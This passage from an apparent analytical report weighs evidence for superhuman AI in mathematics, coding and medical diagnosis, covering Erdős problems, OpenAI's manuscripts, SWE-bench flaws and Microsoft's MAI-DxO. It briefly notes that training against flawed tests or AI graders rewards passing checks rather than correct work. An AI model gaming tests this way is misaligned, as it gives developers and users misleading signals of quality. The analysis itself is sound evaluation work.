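Epoch AI ran five models. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and it solved three more:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
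| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but all the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. Repetition helped less than the 1% example suggests. Astra solved problem 74 every time, while 172 attempts at other problems failed. Its chance of success seems to vary widely between problems, and where the chance is close to zero, a few more attempts won't help.

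These results are hard to compare with the performance of the whole field. The test included only problems that nobody had solved, 68 in all, so the field scores zero by construction and a single AI success beats it. Another 565 problems on Bloom's site already had solutions, most of them from people. A fair comparison would have to include problems that people can solve and AI can't, and this test doesn't identify them.

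The test is also harsh on AI in one respect, because mathematicians normally publish proofs in ordinary language. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof about another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct proof and still run out of money before finishing the Lean code.

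The 3% figure was out of date within weeks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

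*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The 6% may understate what the model can do, since OpenAI could have left out solutions to less interesting problems.

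OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs $100 to $1,000. That estimate is for the successes, so the cost of the failures has to be added. If each of the 4,000 problems cost $500, the total would be $2 million, or about $5,400 for each of the 372 published groups. That is still far less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take.

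The most celebrated result, which did not come from this cheap procedure, concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which remains open, those real parts are all exactly 1/2. The model proved that they are never above 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, never below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip in which the zeros could lie. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a sliver at the edge that gets narrower farther along the strip. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a person who did this would get an "instant Fields Medal", the field's most famous prize (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)).

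Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said before the release that AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Gowers was comparing AI with an individual researcher, but no individual could settle hundreds of open problems in so many branches of mathematics. If most of the solutions hold up, the model surpasses every living mathematician in the breadth of problems it can solve. This is the best available support for Alex Turner's remark that AI is already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics.

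### What a proof assistant can't check

Mathematicians can't yet say how many of the results are correct. About 42% of the main ones come with a proof in Lean. Experts have to check the others, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some may contain errors. Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, explains that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

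Together these are 17 of the 722, or about 2.4%, but this counts only manuscripts in which someone found problems in the first few days. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean versions. The risk is greater when a manuscript depends on other unconfirmed results. One manuscript claims to settle a famous open question by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that it relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

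Lean can check that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten earlier results from Astra. This is easy for the zeta result, because its statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. It is harder when a problem needs many new definitions, because a small error in one can turn a famous conjecture into an easier problem.

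The paper and the Lean code can also contain different proofs. In September, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working together, spent 88 hours on the problem (The Next Web). A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). If so, the result stands, but a mathematician who reads the paper to understand the result is studying a proof that Lean never checked.

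Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that it had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. Those solutions could have passed every check in Lean. An academic has also suggested that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). How the model compares with the field depends partly on whether it did, since a system that finishes a proof people have nearly completed has done less than one that starts from the published literature.

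OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain logic problems. OpenAI published a Lean proof, and a group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 is examining it. They stress that their involvement doesn't certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. OpenAI also released its proof, in all dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry. The third result is a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct, so outsiders can't check it and it should count for very little for now.

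### Choosing questions and building theories

The tests above measure whether AI can solve problems someone else has chosen. Nobody has tested nearly as carefully whether AI can choose questions, build theories or judge which results matter.

Bloom chose the questions for the Erdős benchmark, but it is less clear who chose them for the 722 manuscripts. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that OpenAI's team compiled new sets of unsolved problems after its models mastered the earlier ones. But some mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspect the model came up with a few of the questions, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

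Even if the model posed some of its own problems, that wouldn't show that they were good ones. A proof assistant can check a proof, but not whether a question is worth asking. Experts disagree about that too, and Bloom expects every mathematician to find some choices baffling on any list of top problems. Leech and colleagues say that the release includes solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems compiled that ranking, so it isn't an independent test of AI's judgement.

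There is more evidence about theory-building, but it consists of individual cases. The 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean answers Erdős's question about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, according to Quanta Magazine, related techniques had solved other important problems. Such quick reuse makes the method a real contribution to the field's tools.

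The computer scientist Henry Yuen describes a more typical kind of advance. In 2016 he proved a theorem about how fast the chance of winning falls when players of a quantum game must win many copies at once. OpenAI says its model has now proved a stronger version that he left open. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in other areas probably already know. Leech and colleagues say something similar about the zeta proof, whose stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

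People also do much of their best work by combining known methods, and a model that has read every branch of mathematics may well do this better than anyone. These cases suggest that its greatest strength is combining existing methods rather than inventing the concepts that a new branch needs. Nobody can judge yet whether any of the 372 groups of results contains such concepts.

Part of the difficulty is that the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better. A senior mathematician told a colleague that the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)).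 The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said the release began, rather than completed, the process of human understanding of the results.

Bad writing is a flaw even in a correct proof, because mathematicians use proofs to find out why something is true, and that understanding usually leads to the next theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that people who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. If AI can build on its own results, human readers matter less to the pace of discovery. A few manuscripts in the release rely on others in it, which is weak evidence that AI can do this.

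### Code, where tests check part of the work

Programmers have for decades used automatic tests, which partially check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the expected output. A model can write code, run the tests and train on the results, much as AlphaProof trained on the results of Lean's proof checks.

But a test covers only the inputs somebody thought of. Suppose a model has to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the tests use three pairs of dates in 2025. A function that ignores leap years passes them all. A Lean proof that the function is correct would have to cover every pair of dates, so trying to write one would expose the mistake. Even a complete set of tests doesn't show whether other programmers can maintain the code or whether anyone wanted the feature, as Suleyman pointed out.

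Tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of AI's coding ability, contains 500 real problems from open-source software. A model writes a fix, and the project's tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

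These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. The 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so if their tests rejected every sound solution that differed from the official one, a flawless programmer could score as low as 84%. A model that remembered the official fixes could score higher. Near the top of the scale, a better score could mean better programming, better memory or better guesses about what the tests required, so a lead of a few points there isn't enough to show that AI surpasses programmers. Training against tests like these carries a similar risk, because it rewards the model for passing the tests, whether or not the code is good.

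Studies of what happens after people adopt AI coding tools give a broader measure. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

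The gap has several possible explanations. AI may split the same work into more and smaller changes, which would inflate the activity figures. Programmers may be attempting bigger projects, and some of the extra code may never have been worth releasing. Or the delay may come from work that tests don't cover, such as deciding what to build and reviewing it. The download figures suggest that there wasn't much demand for the extra releases. Since Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied people working with AI tools, their results can't show whether an AI system working alone surpasses the best programmers. But they show that a large gain in the part of the job that computers can check may bring a much smaller gain in the finished product.

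### From checked domains to unchecked ones

People who expect AI's success in mathematics to spread to other fields argue that training teaches the model to reason, and that reasoning is useful everywhere. Members of OpenAI's Olympiad team take this view. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes their method as a way to improve reasoning across many domains.

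Their 2025 result gives this some support. An experimental OpenAI model wrote Olympiad proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. Three former medallists graded the proofs, and only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better, according to Scientific American. OpenAI also says that the model behind the May result on unit distances was a general reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. So AI can do excellent mathematics without a proof assistant checking each attempt. But experts who read an Olympiad proof nearly always agree on whether it is right. Mathematics therefore already had a reliable check that took experts a lot of time, and Lean made checking fast and automatic. Neither experts nor software can check a lawyer's advice to settle a case in this way.

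The 722 manuscripts offer a more direct comparison, because the same model wrote both the proofs, which Lean can check, and the explanations, which it can't. Many of the proofs pass Lean's check, and some would make a mathematician's career, but the explanations are sometimes so bad that experts can't follow them. If ability carried over easily from the checkable part of a task to the rest, the writing should have improved along with the proofs. This evidence is only suggestive, since OpenAI may have put little effort into the writing, and a model can probably learn to explain itself better if people grade its explanations.

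Other AI models can't yet replace a checker. When a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Either the result or the criticism is wrong, and finding out which takes an expert or a Lean proof. A developer who used such a model to grade another would be training the second to give answers that the first rates highly, even if they are wrong.

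Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence about other domains where a computer can easily check complete answers. If developers built an equally good checker for circuit design, for example, AI would likely surpass engineers at the tasks the checker covered. The evidence gets weaker as the checker covers less of the job, and the coding studies suggest that it weakens quickly. Where success depends on human judgement or on outcomes that take years to appear, the results in mathematics mainly show that current models can handle long and difficult reasoning. This makes expert-level performance in such domains more plausible, but claims of superhuman performance need evidence from the domain itself.

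## What medicine shows

Diagnoses can be partly checked. When a medical journal publishes a difficult case, the article usually ends with the final diagnosis, so researchers can hide the ending and compare a system's answer with it. Microsoft used this method to test MAI-DxO, the system behind its claims about medical superintelligence. MAI-DxO named the right disease far more often than the doctors who took the same test. How far this result applies to medicine as a whole depends on how much of a doctor's work the test covers.

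### How the test works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) builds the test from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with two or three sentences, whereas most medical benchmarks give a model all the facts at once and a list of answers to choose from. In one case, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen and cloudy patches on his lung scans.

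The player, a doctor or an AI system, can ask about the patient's history and examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis. Committing ends the case, so the player has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals only what the player asks for. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" and won't interpret a result. In early trials it replied "not available" when the file had no answer, but players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. So the researchers had it invent a result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

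OpenAI's o3 model then grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same. Since o3 also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, it might have favoured answers like its own. To check, doctors graded 112 answers, half from the AI system and half from human players. They disagreed with o3 on five, and o3 had graded four of those too strictly.

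The test also adds up what the investigation would cost. Each visit costs $300, however many questions the player asks before ordering tests, and the test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list. Running the AI adds about 15 cents per case. The later results show costs of thousands of dollars per case, which Punto Informatico probably misunderstood as the price of running the AI.

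### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, but it doesn't connect separate specialist models as the Princeton group proposes. A single general model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
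- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would reveal the same thing, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, then agrees to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures that can run on models from many companies. Microsoft didn't train a new model for it.

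In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 made antibiotic poisoning its working diagnosis. It ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis listed exposure to a poison in the hospital as a possibility, so the panel asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported this, and the panel diagnosed him correctly for $795.

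The panel asked an excellent question, but a language model with the case file answered it in place of a patient. A real patient might have denied drinking hand sanitizer, much as the woman with kidney disease forgot that her ibuprofen was a medicine. When the gatekeeper invented test results, they also always fit the case, whereas real tests are sometimes wrong.

### The 2025 results

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors worked alone, without books, search engines or AI, because the answers to the published cases are online. They attempted as many of the 56 newest cases as they could, spending about 12 minutes on each, while the AI systems did all 304.

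| Player | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The developers also didn't look at those cases until they had finished the design.

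Mustafa Suleyman's essay describes these results less accurately. He wrote that doctors "max out at about 20%", but 20% was their average, and the best doctor scored 41%. He also wrote that doctors need to order many more expensive tests, but the version of MAI-DxO that scored 85% spent 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors.

Cost per correct diagnosis supports him better, at about $14,900 for the doctors, $8,400 for the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and $3,000 for the budget version. On these figures, an insurer could reasonably prefer any of the AI versions, but it would pay more per patient for the most accurate one than for the doctors.

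### The 2026 results

The version that *Science* published in October 2026 addressed two criticisms of the preprint by letting doctors use reference works and adding 325 emergency cases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, against 36.1% for generalist doctors with reference works. On the emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the doctors scored 46.8%. Spider's Web gives the same figures and adds that doctors without reference works scored 22.3% on the journal cases, close to the 19.9% in the preprint.

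Looking things up therefore raised the doctors' score by 14 points. The claim that MAI-DxO is four times as accurate as doctors is roughly true only for doctors who aren't allowed to look things up. Compared with doctors who had reference works, MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate on the journal cases and 1.7 times on the emergency ones.

Most of the lead also comes from the underlying models. Punto Informatico and Inc. Russia report what three of them scored on the journal cases with a short, simple prompt and with MAI-DxO:

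| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

GPT-5 alone was already 42.8 points ahead of the doctors with reference works, about nine tenths of MAI-DxO's lead. Although GPT-5.5 is newer, it did worse on its own than GPT-5 and gained about 15 points from the panel. Its low solo score may be due more to the simple prompt than to gaps in its medical knowledge.

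The MAI-DxO panel also cut costs by about $3,000 per case, from about $8,400 with GPT-5 alone. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) correctly describes the saving as a reduction in estimated diagnostic costs. IBTimes UK reports Microsoft's claim that the tests MAI-DxO chose cost only a third to a half as much as the doctors' tests. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's cost of about $5,400 per case, since doctors in the preprint spent under $3,000. The claim probably refers to a version with a tighter budget.

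The panel made little difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at a similar cost. Microsoft replied that gains shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum, and that MAI-DxO is meant to improve both accuracy and cost.

Errors in the answer key make the first part of that reply plausible. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If those 71 were typical and all belonged to the 325 used in the test, about 47 of the other 254 would have a wrong diagnosis on record, and a perfect diagnostician would score only about 86%. The doctors were scored against the same answer key, so its errors can't explain why they trailed by more than 30 points.

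### What the comparison leaves out

Cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams, and neither took part. Microsoft answers that no single doctor covers all these fields, but Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether AI should be compared with whole hospital teams.

The journal cases can't settle that question. Somebody eventually diagnosed every one of them, so medicine as a whole scores 100% by construction, just as mathematicians scored zero by construction on the Erdős benchmark.

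Even a small group of generalists might do much better than one. If three doctors each had an independent 36% chance of being right, at least one would be right 74% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because doctors tend to miss the same cases and the group would have to recognise the right answer. But the version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5% in 2025 combined several panels in this way, while every doctor worked alone.

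The cases are also unusual. Suleyman called them "an ultimate crossword for doctors" in Kantrowitz's interview *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2025). The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system could recognise common illnesses. Many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the journal cases include no healthy patients. They therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there.

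False alarms could matter a lot in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 people see their doctor because they are tired, and ten of them have a rare, serious disease. A system that catches 83% of these finds about eight. If it also wrongly suspects such a disease in 5% of the other 990, it raises about 50 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven is real. The patients it wrongly flags go through unnecessary worry, blood tests and perhaps a biopsy.

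Microsoft's emergency cases are a partial answer. They come from ordinary hospital records, and MAI-DxO did nearly as well on them as on the journal cases, so its skill extends beyond medical puzzles. But Libnanews explains that all these patients were ill enough to be admitted, and that the set includes only cases with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. It leaves out patients whom the emergency department reassured and sent home, as well as those who went straight to intensive care.

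Both sets of cases consist of text. A player who orders a chest scan gets a written description of it, so somebody has already done the radiologist's work. Spider's Web lists other omissions, including patients who give incomplete information and long-term monitoring. The test scores only the diagnosis, so a system could name every disease correctly and still recommend dangerous treatment. Tabletowo reports that Microsoft's project with the Mayo Clinic will combine several kinds of data collected over time, which would address some of these gaps.

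### The planned hospital trial

To answer the objection that the test is a simulation, Microsoft is relying mainly on a planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their normal care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Dominic King of Microsoft AI wants the study to be the largest of its kind and to include emergency and urgent care. According to Spider's Web, he told The Verge that it could start within a few months.

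This will test whether MAI-DxO can get the facts from frightened, forgetful or embarrassed people, which the simulation couldn't do. It is also a safe way to start, because nobody's treatment depends on the AI. But for the same reason, it can't show whether patients would do better if their doctors followed the AI's advice. That would take a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the system.

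Independent doctors will assess the system's performance. To test for superhuman skill, they would have to check each diagnosis again some weeks later, once it is clear which disease the patient has, instead of relying on their own initial opinion.

Microsoft will be testing its system at Beth Israel, the hospital whose records it has already used. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the database behind the emergency cases, which holds records of about 425,000 emergency visits there between 2011 and 2019. Success at Beth Israel would be weaker evidence that the system would work at a rural clinic with different patients and fewer tests.

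### Doctors' records from a real emergency department

In April 2026, *Science* published another study from Beth Israel and Harvard Medical School, by Peter Brodeur and colleagues. They tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the records of 76 real emergency patients. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, using notes like those a nurse makes when a patient arrives. Two experienced doctors did so in 55% and 50% of cases.

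KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient who had a blood clot in the lung, improved, and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model flagged the patient's history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, and correctly suggested that the lupus had inflamed the heart.

The model worked from unedited records, which are messier than a journal article. But its lead over the better doctor was only about nine patients, and two doctors are too few to represent the profession. The patients had also already been treated, so the model's advice could not affect them. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

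Outside experts were impressed but cautious. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, called the model "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". He said the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates' summary for doctors, recommends using such models only as a second opinion until researchers have tested them during patient care.

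### What happens in actual care

The best evidence that AI can improve care comes from reading breast scans, a much narrower task than diagnosis in general. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, the usual practice, or with help from AI. The software rated each scan's risk, and most low-risk scans went to only one radiologist. In the AI group, radiologists detected 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings.

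Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Radiologists still made the final decisions, so the trial supports using AI with radiologists rather than AI alone.

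A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model in conditions closer to everyday medicine. It covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The study found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they weren't feeling better. OpenAI had an interest in the result because its model powered the tool.

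A model that does well on written cases can still fail to help ordinary people who use it. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the group without them. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the problem arose in the conversation between the person and the model, which MAI-DxO's test replaces with a cooperative gatekeeper.

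Google has begun to study that conversation with real patients. In October 2026, *The Lancet* published Google's study of AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, in urgent-care visits where doctors watched each exchange live. Punto Informatico notes that Google ran the study with Beth Israel, the hospital where Microsoft plans its own trial.

Hospitals also use AI for jobs that need no superhuman skill. Duffy (2026), in *One of the world’s most prominent hospitals is testing how AI can*, reports that the Mayo Clinic runs about 150 AI models, including one that sorts and summarises patients' old records. Alexander Ryu, a doctor there, says it saves him five to 30 minutes of preparation per visit, which he can spend with the patient. This is one doctor's estimate and doesn't show whether patients get better, but a tool like this could be valuable even if it does the job no better than a person.

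Gains on written cases have therefore carried over only in part to clinical practice. Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer mistakes with AI, and radiologists in Sweden found more cancers with it. In both studies, AI did a limited task and a professional could overrule it. Neither tested an AI system practising medicine on its own.

### Does MAI-DxO meet the conditions for superintelligence?

A claim of superintelligence in medicine has to settle the same six choices as any other domain-specific claim. The MAI-DxO results support it to very different degrees:

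| Choice | What the results cover | Met for medicine as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Choosing questions and tests, and naming the disease | No: treatment, examination and follow-up are missing |
| Comparator | Generalists working alone | No: specialists and teams are missing |
| Margin | 47 points on journal cases, 34 on emergency cases | Yes, against these doctors |
| Reliability | Average accuracy on two sets of cases | Not shown: false alarms are unmeasured |
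| Resources | Reference works, but no colleagues | Partly |
| Test or real conditions | Simulation from written records | No |

A narrower claim has much stronger support. MAI-DxO is far better than a generalist working alone at diagnosing difficult written cases. That is the right comparison for a remote clinic, but not for a hospital with specialists. Both would also need to know how often the system wrongly suggests that healthy people are ill.

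Suleyman forecasts that medical superintelligence will arrive within a few years, but he is more cautious about when patients could rely on it. In June 2026 he said it would take "many years" to make the model Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic accurate enough for high-stakes health questions (Duffy, 2026, *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions*). If both forecasts are right, Microsoft could announce a medical superintelligence years before patients can safely depend on one.

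## Whether specialist or general models lead in a domain

Superhuman skill in a domain can come from a general system or a specialized one. MAI-DxO runs on general models such as GPT-5.5, which can also draft a contract or fix a program, while AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't do either of those tasks.

If specialist models lead, a company could, for example, build the world's best medical diagnosis system without also building something good at law, persuasion or hacking. If general models lead, a system that is strong in medicine will also be strong in many other domains, because the same training produces all of these abilities. A company that wanted a narrow system would then have to accept a worse one or restrict what customers can do with a general model.

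Theory doesn't settle whether specialist or general models lead in a domain, since the No Free Lunch theorem favours neither on real problems. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where companies sell both kinds to the same doctors.

### Clinical tools against general models

The best-known comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Vishwanath and colleagues, at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, evaluated two products built for doctors against three general models and, in one test, against the AI summary above Google's search results. One product, OpenEvidence, answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. The other, UpToDate Expert AI, comes from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work.

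The researchers used 500 exam-style questions from MedQA and 500 tasks from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built with doctors. They also took 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve doctors graded the answers to those 100 from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores:

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | NYU doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
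|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models won all three tests, although Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by just three questions out of 500. The researchers concluded that the clinical tools are "likely safe for routine use" but not superior to the general models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

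OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It claims the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The company says the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the study and says the team disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and their institution require.

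The complaints about MedQA and HealthBench are reasonable. The MedQA answers are public, so a general model may have seen them in training. HealthBench comes from OpenAI, whose model scored highest on it by almost nine points, and AI models graded the answers. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, says such graders "tend to reward family resemblance". That leaves the 100 NYU questions as the best evidence, and two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed also found them the most compelling part.

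On those questions, the doctors found no statistically significant difference in safety. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, suspects the general models benefited from being more fluent. UpToDate Expert AI also refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models, so how refusals were scored could affect the comparison. If each refusal received the lowest score of 1, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini.

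### Tests that the clinical tools won

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a second comparison. The resulting preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users, lightly reworded for privacy. The graders were 149 American doctors, who each received questions in their own specialty. They saw two unlabelled answers side by side and chose the better one on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

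A system's "win difference" is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the results were:

| | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
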